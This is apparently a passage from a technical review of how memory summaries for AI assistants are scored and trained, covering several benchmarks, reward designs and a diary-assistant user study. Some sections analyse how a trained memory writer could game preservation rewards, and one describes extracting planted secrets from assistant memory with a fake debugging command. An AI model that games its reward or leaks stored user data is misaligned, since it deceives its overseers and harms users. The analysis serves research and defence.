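| Yu and colleagues | 5,000 tokens in the main test | Whole memory or retrieved entries | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exact wording |
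| Yuan and colleagues | None | 5 entries | GPT-5-mini | Model judge |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | 3 to 20 entries, or 200 to 2,000 tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Model judge |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Varied, in some tests over 20,000 tokens | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | Model judge |

Grading affects the size of the results in *WhenLoss* but probably not their direction. Suppose the readers' true accuracy with the evidence was about 87 percent, GPT-4o's score under the benchmark's own judge, instead of 53 percent, and the strict rule rejected the same share of correct answers in every condition. All the differences would then be about 1.6 times as large. The ordinary summary would lose about 15 points at writing and 10 at retrieval, instead of 9 and 6, so writing would still account for the larger loss. EPC's advantage would be about 8 points instead of 5.

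The lenient judges in the other studies could have the opposite effect, making memory writing look less important than it is. If a judge accepts "in the spring" when the correct answer is "mid-March", losing the exact date from the summary doesn't lower the score.

The usefulness of compression depends on the reader model. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama model got much worse once it had more than about 3,000 tokens of retrieved text, while GPT-4o kept improving beyond 20,000. Zhou and colleagues found that memory systems beat the original text on LongMemEval-S at every token limit with a 1.7-billion-parameter reader, but only at the 200-token limit with larger readers. A short summary is therefore more useful to a reader that is weak or can read very little. But this can't explain the large losses Yu and colleagues found when memories were written, because their three readers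 were all strong and agreed closely.

The limit on storage explains much more, as the results for raw text show most clearly. Storing raw pieces of conversation was the best method with two of the three kinds of search in the study by Yuan and colleagues, but it was the worst of the seven methods in *WhenLoss*, with a score of 0.22 from the whole memory. Raw storage keeps everything when there is no limit, but with room for only 5,000 tokens, it keeps the last 25 pieces of the conversation and deletes the other 96 percent.

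The results in *WhenLoss* for different memory sizes support the same conclusion. At 2,000 tokens, the ordinary summary lost about 20 points during writing and 5 during retrieval. At 20,000 tokens, it lost 1 or 2 points during writing and 8 during retrieval, which is consistent with the view that retrieval matters more. A developer with a large memory budget could therefore measure preservation perfectly and learn very little about later answers, because summaries of that size would hardly differ in preservation.

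Memory writers can also drop useful details when storage is unlimited. None of the systems in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues had a storage limit, yet those that rewrote conversations as facts still lost 9 to 23 points with retrieval bypassed. They left out details that their instructions or models classed as unimportant. Mem0's score on BEAM rose from 43 to 54 percent when a different model wrote its memories, with the same retriever and reader. A preservation score could still identify the better writer for such a system if it counts the dates and changes of plan that the weaker one leaves out.

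## Training experiments: when the score becomes the goal

A score that predicts later usefulness among ordinary summaries may stop predicting it once developers train a summarizer to raise the score. The experiments below use a preservation measure as a training signal, then check the answers produced using the resulting memories. Most derive the signal from the question that the memory will be used to answer, so it is closer to evidence recall than to source coverage.

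### Letting the writer see the question

Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent*, first measured how much more useful a summary is when the model writing it knows the question in advance. They sampled 500 LoCoMo questions and found the part of the conversation each one was about. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, summarized that part either with no other information or with the question and correct answer provided. The same model then answered the question from the summary. Providing the question and answer during summarization nearly doubled the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap.

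This is a generous upper limit. The writer saw the answer as well as the question, so its summary could state the answer in wording that scores well on F1. The reader was also given the right summary, without having to find it in a larger memory.

In a second test, the writer didn't see the question but had a few worked examples. Each example contained a different question, its answer, the relevant conversation, and a summary written with the question and answer in view. Summaries by a writer who had seen these examples did better than ordinary ones in every combination tested. Examples about dates helped most with questions about dates, and a mix of question types kept most of the benefit. The writer of the ordinary summaries had no examples, so part of the gain may come from seeing what a short, factual entry looks like.

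Lei and colleagues then trained this behaviour into the writer, in a system they call MemSuit. A teacher model writes memory entries for a block of 20 turns from the block itself, a question about it and the answer. A student model is given only the block and learns to reproduce the teacher's text. In use, the student writes the memory without the teacher, before anyone has asked a question.

### Evidence lost for other questions

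Training on single questions can teach a model to discard facts that other questions would need. Suppose a block of conversation covers the budget for the Lisbon trip, the shellfish allergy and the rejected hotel, and the teacher model is given the question "What is my budget?" A summary made for that question will keep the 1,200 euros and drop the rest. A student model that imitates it learns to omit facts like the allergy. The paper calls this collateral erasure.

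The remedy is to have the teacher write several entries for each block, with only one of them tied to the question. Under its instructions, the teacher must first draft entries that cover everything in the block, roughly one per turn, as if it didn't have the question. It then checks that at least one entry contains the evidence in its original wording. If none does, it adds or revises a single entry and leaves the others unchanged.

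If the teacher follows these instructions, the question changes the training text only where the first draft missed something. The student is also instructed to cover everything. In practice, the method starts from a high-coverage writer and corrects the omissions that would have prevented a correct answer, although the paper presents it as an alternative to optimizing for coverage and faithfulness.

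### What the trained writer gained

Lei and colleagues trained on two of LoCoMo's ten conversations, validated on one and tested on the other seven. They also trained the retriever to match questions with the teacher's entries. The table shows F1, averaged over four question types, for two models, each serving as both writer and reader.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MemSuit | 35.6 | 25.0 |
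| Untrained writer, trained retriever | 33.4 | 21.5 |
| Trained writer, untrained retriever | 31.8 | 23.1 |
| Neither trained | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Best other memory system | 30.1 | 21.3 |

With the trained retriever in place, training the writer added 2.2 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen, far less than the near doubling from seeing the question and answer. For Llama, training the retriever helped more than training the writer, and a preservation score would not have measured the gain from the retriever.

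Another comparison removes the question from the teacher but keeps its way of splitting a block into entries. With Qwen, a student of this teacher averages 23.0 across the four reported scores, against 25.0 for the complete system. So about 2 of the 3.5 points came from showing the teacher the question, and the rest came from imitating a teacher that wrote well-separated entries. Showing the teacher the question helped most on dates (28.7 against 24.8), but on open-ended questions the version without it scored slightly higher.

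Even the 2-point gain may overstate how much more the memory preserves. The teacher had to keep the evidence word for word, and F1 gives higher scores to answers that repeat the reference's words. The difference might be smaller with a grader that accepted paraphrases.

The advantage didn't carry over to another benchmark. On 50 LongMemEval questions, MemSuit scored 28.2 when its writer was trained on LoCoMo and 30.9 when it was trained on LongMemEval. SimpleMem, which has no such training, scored 28.9. Fifty questions are too few to separate these scores reliably, but they differ in the direction we would expect if the writer had learned which details LoCoMo's questions ask about. Lei and colleagues call this sensitivity inherent in the approach, because the teacher's choices reflect the questions it was given.

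### Rewarding memory that supports the answer

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for writing a memory that contains enough information to answer a question. *AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that answers questions about long documents, not conversations. The model has the question throughout. It looks up page images, writes short findings into a working memory as it goes, and then answers.

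A correct answer was poor evidence that the model had written a good memory. The researchers gave an untrained version of the model the correct pages for 500 questions. It answered 181 correctly, but in 77 of those cases (42.5 percent) a second model that had only the question and the working memory couldn't reproduce the answer. The first model had found the answer on the page but written a memory too vague to be useful. A reward based only on final answers does not penalize this.

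The AWM reward therefore depends on two tests, the final answer and the answer that a frozen reader gives from memory alone:

| | Memory supports the answer | Memory doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 2 | 0 |
| Final answer wrong | −0.1 | −1 |

The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that, early in training, one attempt in eight succeeds fully, one gets the right answer with a useless memory, and six fail both tests. The average reward is −0.5, so the attempt with the useless memory is above average and training reinforces it. Suppose that later five succeed fully, one has a useless memory and two fail both tests. The average is now 1, so training discourages such an attempt. This encourages the model to get answers right first and improve its notes afterwards.

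The comparison removes the memory signal and rewards only final answers during training. Both versions started from the same model, which had already learned from example solutions.

| | Before either reward | Final answer only | AWM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MMLongBench-Doc | 49.2% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy, LongDocURL | 55.7% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| Right answers that memory couldn't support, MMLongBench-Doc | 17.7% | 19.9% | 17.2% |

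Rewarding only final answers made the memory slightly worse by the last measure, and adding the memory signal reversed this. The differences are small, and with 1,082 questions in MMLongBench-Doc, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 3 points either way. But the results agree across the two benchmarks, and the signal improved the final answers as well as the notes.

Training did not improve the notes for every type of question. For questions about tables, the share of correct answers that had no support in memory rose from 15 to 24 percent, even though accuracy went up by 3 points. For questions about page layout, that share rose from 5 to 16 percent, but there were only 32 such questions. For questions that mixed text and images, it fell from 36 to 22 percent.

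A model can score well with the frozen reader by writing the answer into memory without any evidence. Zhou and colleagues considered penalizing this but decided against it, because a finding may legitimately contain the answer, such as a figure read from a chart. They did check some memories that GPT-4o had written for a separate test. After they removed every memory containing the exact answer, the reader still got 32 percent of the remaining questions right, so copied answers can't explain all of its success. That check didn't cover the trained model's memories. The evaluation also used the same reader as the training, so some of the improvement in memory could be wording that suits that reader.

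### Rewarding each update

AWM scores a memory once, at the end. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores every change to it. The model in this study, ReMemR1, reads a long collection of documents piece by piece, with the question in view, and rewrites its memory after each piece. It can also search its own earlier memories. The reward for the update at step $t$ is the change in recall:

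$$r_t = \text{recall}(y, m_t) - \text{recall}(y, m_{t-1})$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $m_t$ is the memory after the update, and recall is the share of the answer's words that appear in the memory. (The paper prints the two texts in the opposite order, but its explanation supports this reading.) An update gains reward by adding the answer's words and loses reward by deleting them. Over a whole document collection, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the recall of the final memory. The scorer needs the right answer, so it couldn't score a memory when it is written if the question comes later.

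Matching words is a crude test of progress. One question in the paper asks which of two films, *Is There Justice?* or *The Barrier of Flames*, had the director who died first. In the paper's example, an older system wrote only, after its first step, that the text did not give the directors' names or death dates for either film. That sentence contains both titles, so it would earn full recall even though it has no information about either director. Recording a director's death date, which the answer depends on, would then earn zero.

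ReMemR1's training protects against this by giving most of the weight to the final answer. Shi and colleagues varied that weight and measured accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Weight on the final answer | 200 documents | 1,600 documents | 6,400 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 66.1% |
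| 50% | 62.2% | 58.3% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 45.7% | 52.0% |

A small amount of step-by-step reward seems to have raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points in these columns, but that is within the noise. With 80 percent of the weight on the final answer, accuracy rose from 64 to 74 percent when the number of documents doubled from 200 to 400, which makes no sense as a real effect. The harm from too much step-by-step reward is much clearer. With 20 percent of the weight on the final answer, accuracy with 1,600 documents was 18 points lower than when only the final answer was rewarded. The 50 percent setting also collapsed partway through training, so its figures in the table presumably come from before the collapse.

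Here an immediate signal damaged the result it was meant to improve, but the experiment doesn't establish that the recall reward was responsible. Shi and colleagues changed the weight of the whole step-by-step part, which also includes rewards for useful searches of earlier memories and for correct formatting.

### Separate marks for faithfulness and usefulness

LazyMem, which keeps the original messages and compresses them only after a question arrives, uses the most detailed reward of these systems. One part checks which messages the model kept. It gives credit for keeping those that annotators marked as evidence and for dropping the others, with more weight on keeping evidence. The other part uses the judge's marks for faithfulness ($f$) and utility ($u$), each from 0 to 2, to score the compressed text of every kept message:

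$$Q = \begin{cases} (f+u)/4 & \text{if } f > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } f = 0 \end{cases}$$

Text that the source doesn't support scores 0, however helpful it looks. Text that is fully faithful but useless for the question scores 0.5, and text that is partly faithful and fully useful scores 0.75. This part of the reward is the average score of the messages the model kept, so leaving out a necessary message doesn't directly lower it. The penalty for that has to come from the first part.

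Yu and colleagues compared the LazyMem model at three stages. With instructions alone, it led to correct answers on 41 of 100 LongMemEval questions. That rose to 73 after the model learned from a stronger model's examples, and to 85 after reinforcement learning. On LoCoMo, which was not used in training, the scores were 56, 63 and 68 percent. The final stage hardly changed how often the output had the right format, so the improvement probably came from better selection and compression. But that stage introduced both the reward for keeping evidence and the marks for faithfulness and utility, so the comparison can't show what the marks contributed.

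Accuracy on questions about users' preferences stayed at 1 in 6 after the training on examples and rose to 4 in 6 after reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the utility mark to phrase preferences in a form that helps with recommendations, but they call this tentative because there are only six questions.

The annotators could attribute 15 of the remaining errors to a stage. Compression caused 13 of them, including nine on questions that combine several sessions. The model had usually kept the right messages but cut a detail from each that looked minor. The reward can miss this problem because its judge marks one message at a time and can find each text faithful and useful even when the set is incomplete. A 32-billion-parameter model with no special training made only two compression errors on these questions, so using a better model to write the compressed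 texts fixed more of this problem than the reward did.

### Which rewards need the later question

These results are encouraging for training on memory quality, but each signal depended on knowing the question.

| Training signal | Does the writer see the question? | What the scorer or teacher knows |
|---|---|---|
| MemSuit | No, only its teacher does | The benchmark's question and answer |
| AWM | Yes | The question and answer |
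| Change in recall (ReMemR1) | Yes | The answer |
| LazyMem | Yes | The question, answer and marked evidence |
| Questions generated from the conversation | No | Only the generated questions |

AWM, ReMemR1 and LazyMem compute their rewards within a single task. Each system gets the question first and writes memory to answer it, with no later session involved. These rewards are available immediately, but a writer that summarizes a conversation in April can't use them for a question that arrives in June. MemSuit's writer works before the question arrives, as a deployed writer must, and its training uses questions about finished conversations. A developer could do something similar with records of what past users asked.

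Only the last row describes a score computed from the present session alone. Fei and colleagues, *MemBuilder* and *Fine-Mem* all train conversational memory partly or wholly on such a score. Lei and colleagues propose something similar, adding generated questions to MemSuit's training set so that it reflects more than one benchmark's questions. Expected Predictive Compression gained a few points from guessed questions without any training, which makes the idea plausible. A clean test would train the same writer twice, once on generated questions and once on questions from real later sessions, and compare the two versions on questions that neither had seen.

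Hidden signals can still arise under an immediate reward, even though some researchers prefer immediate rewards as a way to avoid them. AWM rewards any text that leads a frozen reader to the right answer, which is close to the setup in which the hidden signal returned in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment. MemSuit trains its student only to copy a teacher's text, which people can inspect before training starts, and doesn't reward the student when a reader succeeds.

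### How training can break the correlation

A writer under a size limit can raise its coverage by preferring facts that take few words to state. Suppose the Lisbon summary has room for 20 words. Five of the six facts take four words each, and the sixth, which hotel the user rejected and why, takes twelve. The writer can reach the maximum coverage of 5/6 only by leaving out the hotel. A writer trained on many such conversations would learn to drop reasons, conditions and rejected options, which are long, and keep names and dates, which are short. Weighting the facts by importance helps only if the extra weight given to longer facts more than makes up for their extra length. This incentive follows from how the score is calculated, but how strongly a trained writer would respond to it is conjecture.

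With no size limit, the easiest way to raise coverage is to copy the whole conversation, which earns a perfect score without compressing anything. Uncompressed text can also make answers worse. Yu and colleagues found that their answering model got 75 of 100 LongMemEval questions right when given 50 retrieved messages in full, and 85 right after LazyMem compressed the search results. A length penalty removes the incentive to copy everything, but it again rewards leaving out facts that take many words to state.

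The study by Tang and colleagues is the clearest documented case of harm from a reward based only on the present text. The easy tests in the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues are less comparable, because the same model wrote the tests and had to pass them. A memory writer is usually tested with questions from a separate model, so it can't make them easier.

The summary writer can still learn which questions that model tends to generate. If most of them concern names, places and the main topic, the writer will score well by recording those details as ready answers and neglecting everything else. Fei and colleagues' traps, which penalise stored pleasantries, discourage one kind of padding but not this. MemSuit's results make the risk credible because its advantage disappeared when the questions came from another benchmark, although those questions came from people and annotators,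 not a generator. Developers could check for the problem by also scoring the writer during training on a second set of questions, written by a different model or by people. Both scores should rise if the writer is learning to preserve useful information, but only the first will rise if it is learning the generator's usual questions.

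## Deployed use and tasks beyond factual recall

The experiments so far have tested memories using questions with known answers. People who use an assistant every day seldom quiz it about past conversations, and may care more about whether its replies take account of what they said before.

### A diary assistant with real users

In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied this outside the laboratory. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with Luke, an assistant built on GPT-4.1-mini. They rated their satisfaction with each of the 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7.

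The system randomly gave each session one of seven kinds of memory. The simplest was a running summary of at most 150 words. Three others added to this summary the most important 10, 50 or 100 percent of the user's earlier messages, as ranked by a model trained on human ratings of importance. The last three added only ten messages, retrieved from those sets.

On three existing benchmarks, including LoCoMo, accuracy rose from 20 percent with the summary alone to 70 percent with all the messages. User satisfaction did not rise with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for each user's rating habits, average satisfaction for every kind of memory was within about 0.06 standard deviations of the average for the summary alone.

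The researchers then used a model to search the transcripts for explicit references to earlier conversations, and people checked what it found. Users prompted Luke's memory 72 times, 10 times by asking ("Do you remember...?") and 62 times by mentioning something from an earlier session. For each occasion, the researchers prepared three to five questions about the facts involved. In one test, the model being tested answered these questions directly. In the other, it replied to the user's actual message, and a judge model decided whether the reply showed memory of the topic.

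For example, one user said she would relax with the music Luke had recommended. Given the whole history, the model could name the artists when asked, but its reply to her message wished her a peaceful moment and mentioned none of them.

| Memory | Direct questions answered correctly | Replies that show memory |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 44.9% | 23.6% |
| Summary and all messages | 78.8% | 22.2% |
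| Summary and ten messages retrieved from all | 62.2% | 26.4% |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 58.3% |
| Letta | 61.4% | 56.9% |

The researchers tested the last two systems afterwards, so no users rated them. Mem0 answered fewer direct questions than the plain summary did, but it showed memory in more than twice as many replies. A developer who chose between them by direct questions would have picked the summary. (Letta writes its replies through its own procedure, which makes it less comparable.)

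Sumida and colleagues emphasize a larger gap. With the full message history, the model answered 79 percent of the direct questions, but its natural replies included only 8 percent of the same facts. This gap overstates the problem, because Luke's instructions ask for one or two sentences, and a good reply about music doesn't need to list every artist. The judge's verdict is a fairer test, and the model still did badly. Of its 72 replies with the full history, the judge found that 28 were generic and 17 contained invented memories.

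A stronger model helped, but giving it more memory didn't. GPT-5.5 showed memory in 53 percent of replies when given only the summary and 52 percent when given all the messages.

### What the ratings could detect

The ratings may be flat because the summaries already contained what users needed. Sumida and colleagues argue against this by counting the words that the summaries share with the facts being tested. Only one of the 72 summaries contained at least half of the facts' content words, and 11 contained less than a tenth. Yet the model answered 45 percent of the direct questions with only the summaries as memory, so counting words probably underestimates what the summaries kept, though some answers may have been easy to guess.

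Statistical power is a bigger concern. The main analysis excluded 11 users, nine of whom gave nearly the same rating every time, which left 1,270 sessions from 29 users. This sample gave an 85 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, but only a 21 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1. The study can therefore rule out a large average benefit from extra memory, but not a small one.

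A large average benefit was never likely, though. Users explicitly prompted Luke's memory in only 48 of the 1,270 sessions, or just under 4 percent. If perfect memory had raised satisfaction by a whole standard deviation in those sessions and made no difference elsewhere, the overall average would have risen by 0.04. The study could not have detected that. (Memory may also help when nobody mentions it, and a search for explicit references would miss those cases.)

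Within the 48 sessions, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when a reply showed memory, but was unrelated to accuracy on direct questions. This is weak evidence, since only 11 sessions included a successful reply, and the result is statistically significant under some tests but not others. Memory also wasn't randomized in this comparison, so a conversation that was going well for other reasons might have produced both the better reply and the higher rating.

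The design limits the conclusions in other ways. Every session had a summary, so the study measured the value of adding detail to a summary, not of having one. The kind of memory changed from session to session, so users had no chance to get used to a good memory or give up on a bad one. They were also under contract to write about 2,000 words a month, so the study couldn't show whether poor memory makes people stop using a system.

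Satisfaction reflects only what the user notices. Someone who gets a sympathetic reply about their day loses little if the assistant has forgotten which pianist it recommended. An assistant that helps with work or health could forget a changed deadline or a shellfish allergy and still give a pleasant, plausible answer, which the user might rate highly until something went wrong. Extending the null result to such assistants would be a mistake, and Sumida and colleagues warn that a diary may not represent task-oriented use. A better measure for those assistants would be how often they make errors or users have to repeat themselves.

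### Using a remark without being asked

*Locomo-Plus* tests whether a model uses something the user said earlier without being asked about it. In its opening example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. A good answer takes the exam into account, although the question doesn't mention it. The researchers had language models write pairs of remarks like these. They removed pairs in which the two remarks had similar wording, checked by hand that the rest required memory, and inserted those into LoCoMo conversations. A judge model checks whether the reply acknowledges or adapts to the earlier remark.

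All the systems did much worse on this test than on LoCoMo's factual questions. The table shows some of those that used GPT-4o:

| Memory | Factual questions | Unprompted use |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| A-Mem | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| SeCom | 57.5% | 14.9% |
| Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |
| Best of three simple retrievers | 45.3% | 15.6% |

The paper treats the gap as evidence that factual benchmarks don't measure an important ability. Factual scores do greatly overstate how often a system will use the facts it can recall, but the two scores rank the systems in nearly the same order. The rank correlation works out to 0.93 across all 17 models and memory systems in the paper's results, and 0.89 across the seven that used GPT-4o. Factual recall was therefore a good guide to which system would do better, at least in these results. However, the memory systems differ by only a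 few points, so their exact order means little.

Strict judging may also explain some of the low scores. In one test case, a user says they are saving for a vintage car and later remarks that camping trips make them happier than buying things. A reply that talks only about camping would fail, though many people would be content with it.

The diary study provides some evidence that users don't always want reminders. When Luke brought up an earlier topic unprompted, users continued with it in only 19 of 64 cases. In the eight cases where the reminder was badly timed, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Eight cases are very few, but they suggest that a system can also use its memory too much, which a score for the stored text would not detect.

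### Tasks that continue across sessions

Other tasks require an agent to act on what it learned earlier. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a series of linked jobs in separate sessions. The agent might buy a camera in one session and, in the next, have to remember which one it bought to choose a lens that fits. The benchmark has 701 such tasks, covering shopping, group travel, web research, and proofs in mathematics and physics.

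Few agents finished the tasks. None of the memory or retrieval systems completed a shopping task, and no system of any kind completed a travel plan. He et al. contrast this with the near-perfect scores that such systems get on LoCoMo, and conclude that good recall doesn't translate into good performance on tasks that require action. That may be right, but low scores on a hard test don't show that recall fails to predict which systems will do better on it. Their main results don't include LoCoMo scores for the same systems, so those results can't show whether recall and task performance are correlated.

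The travel tasks are probably too hard to measure memory. Each traveller needs an itinerary with 30 slots, and some slots depend on other people's choices, such as a hotel rated at least two levels above Rebecca's. Agents failed even when given the whole history, so a better summary probably wouldn't improve the result much. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated these tasks with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and even with partial credit, agents scored between 2.6 and 4.0 percent with every kind of memory.

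Partial credit in the original study allows a more useful comparison. The agent in every row is GPT-5-mini.

| What the agent could use | Shopping steps completed | Travel constraints met | Web research tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 58% | 52% | 6% |
| Retrieval systems, average of four | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| Memory systems, average of five | 41% | 24% | 15% |

The memory systems, most of which condense what they store, did worst on shopping and travel, where the agent needs exact product features or time slots. On web research, where a single session can exceed 120,000 tokens, selecting from the history worked better than supplying all of it. Systems that retrieved from the records did slightly better on average than the memory systems. So preserving detail matters for action as well as for answering questions, but the agent must also be able to find that detail.

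### Facts that are no longer true

Source coverage gives credit for every fact in a conversation, including those that a later conversation replaces. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark for measuring the harm that these replaced facts can do. It simulates ten users whose preferences, plans and budgets keep changing over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average almost 2,000 sessions. Systems have to recall facts, reason about them (for instance, to work out how much of a budget is left) and make recommendations.

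Each question comes with a list of current facts that the answer should include and outdated ones that it should leave out. The benchmark's score, forgetting-aware memory accuracy (FAMA), is

$$\text{FAMA} = \max\big(0,\ P - \lambda(1-F)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of current facts that the answer includes, and $F$ is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. $N_{\text{presence}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the numbers of current and outdated facts on the two lists.

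Suppose the user has moved her Lisbon departure from 14 to 21 May and asks for a summary of her plans. An answer scores 1 if it includes Lisbon, her sister and 21 May, and leaves out 14 May. If it gives both dates, it scores $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. If it gives only the old date, it scores $2/3 - 1/4 = 0.42$. The penalty for giving both dates is arguably too small, since the user still doesn't know when to leave.

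The penalty can change which system scores highest. On the monthly histories, when only current facts counted, MemoryOS (112.8 out of 300, summed over the three tasks) and A-Mem (112.0) scored higher than Nemori (105.4). With the penalty, Nemori led with 90.0, ahead of MemoryOS (84.4) and A-Mem (82.5). On the weekly and quarterly histories, however, the six memory systems ranked in the same order with and without the penalty.

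The memory systems' average penalty grew with the length of the history, from 18 points over a week to 29.5 over a quarter. (These are the paper's own averages, which don't quite match the individual penalties it lists.) The increase makes sense, because a longer history contains more facts that have since changed.

How much outdated facts matter depends on the task. For each of three tasks, Uddin and colleagues examined 25 errors made by the memory system that did best on it. Outdated memory caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. For example, one system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved on from non-fiction to contemporary novels. Errors on the other two tasks usually occurred because the system retrieved only some of the facts it needed. Deleting more from memory would have avoided many of the bad recommendations, but it could have made the other errors more common.

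Deleting old facts is also risky because users sometimes ask about or return to them. In Zhang's experiment with event logs, a memory that kept only the latest record failed when a later event revoked that record. Marking a fact as replaced, with the date, avoids both problems if the summary has room. A preservation score could reward this by giving credit for an old fact only when the summary marks it as old.

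### Entries that distract the reader

Even facts that are still true can make a reply worse when they are unrelated to the question. *Memory Makes the Difference* (Wang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) sorts retrieved messages by their role in answering a question. Answer memories contain the answer, clarifying memories identify what the question refers to, such as who "my manager" is, and enriching memories add useful detail. Distracting memories look relevant but mislead, and irrelevant memories are off topic.

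The researchers gave GPT-4o only the answer memories, then added one other kind of memory at a time. A judge model scored each reply on several qualities, including accuracy and whether it respected constraints from earlier conversations. The next table shows the share of changed scores that improved, so 50 percent means gains and losses were equally common. Each cell lists the figure for LongMemEval first, then the figure for another benchmark, Long-MT-Bench+.

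| Added to the answer memories | Accuracy | Respect for earlier constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | 60% / 100% | 75% / 100% |
| Enriching | 53% / 65% | 50% / 71% |
| Distracting | 42% / 50% | 39% / 33% |
| Irrelevant | 46% / 53% | 38% / 36% |

Irrelevant memories hardly affected accuracy. But when they changed how well a reply respected earlier constraints, the change was usually for the worse, which a test with only factual questions would have missed. The figures exclude replies whose scores stayed the same, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some rest on very few cases. The memories were also original messages, not summaries.

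Preservation scores can also miss clarifying memories. A note that Dana is the user's manager may look trivial when the writer stores it, and it doesn't contain any of Dana's advice. But if the user later asks what their manager advised, the reader may not know whose advice to look for without that note. Evidence recall will count the note only if the list of evidence includes facts that identify people as well as facts that state answers.

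### Private data

Leaving information out of memory can also protect the user. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues from the software company Workday, measured how easily someone who can talk to an assistant can extract secrets from its memory. The researchers planted random codes in 500 LongMemEval histories, in messages that no benchmark question depended on. They stored each history as original messages, key personal facts or one-sentence summaries, and tried to extract the codes with direct questions, indirect questions and a fake debugging command.

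| Model and stored text | Questions answered correctly | Secrets extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original messages | 57% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B, key facts | 52% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one sentence | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini, original messages | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini, key facts | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one sentence | 52% | 2% |

Storing key facts cut extraction by about 60 percent and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. In a smaller test of a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 12 points. A source coverage score would have fallen with each missing code, so the memory that leaked most would have scored highest.

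Random codes are an easy case, because a writer looking for key personal facts has little reason to keep them. The same writer would look for a diagnosis or a salary, which are also private. Chen and colleagues concede that their codes are unlike the information people usually ask a system to forget. The 60 percent reduction may therefore not apply to the private facts that matter most to users.

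Summaries also make deletion harder because they create a second copy of the information. When the researchers deleted a secret from the original messages but left the key facts alone, they could still extract it in 21 percent of cases with Gemma and 22 percent with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as with no deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, deleting the affected entry, or blacking out the secret in every copy each reduced this to zero. The researchers tested only 50 histories and searched for exact copies of the secret codes, so they would have missed a private fact that survived in other words.
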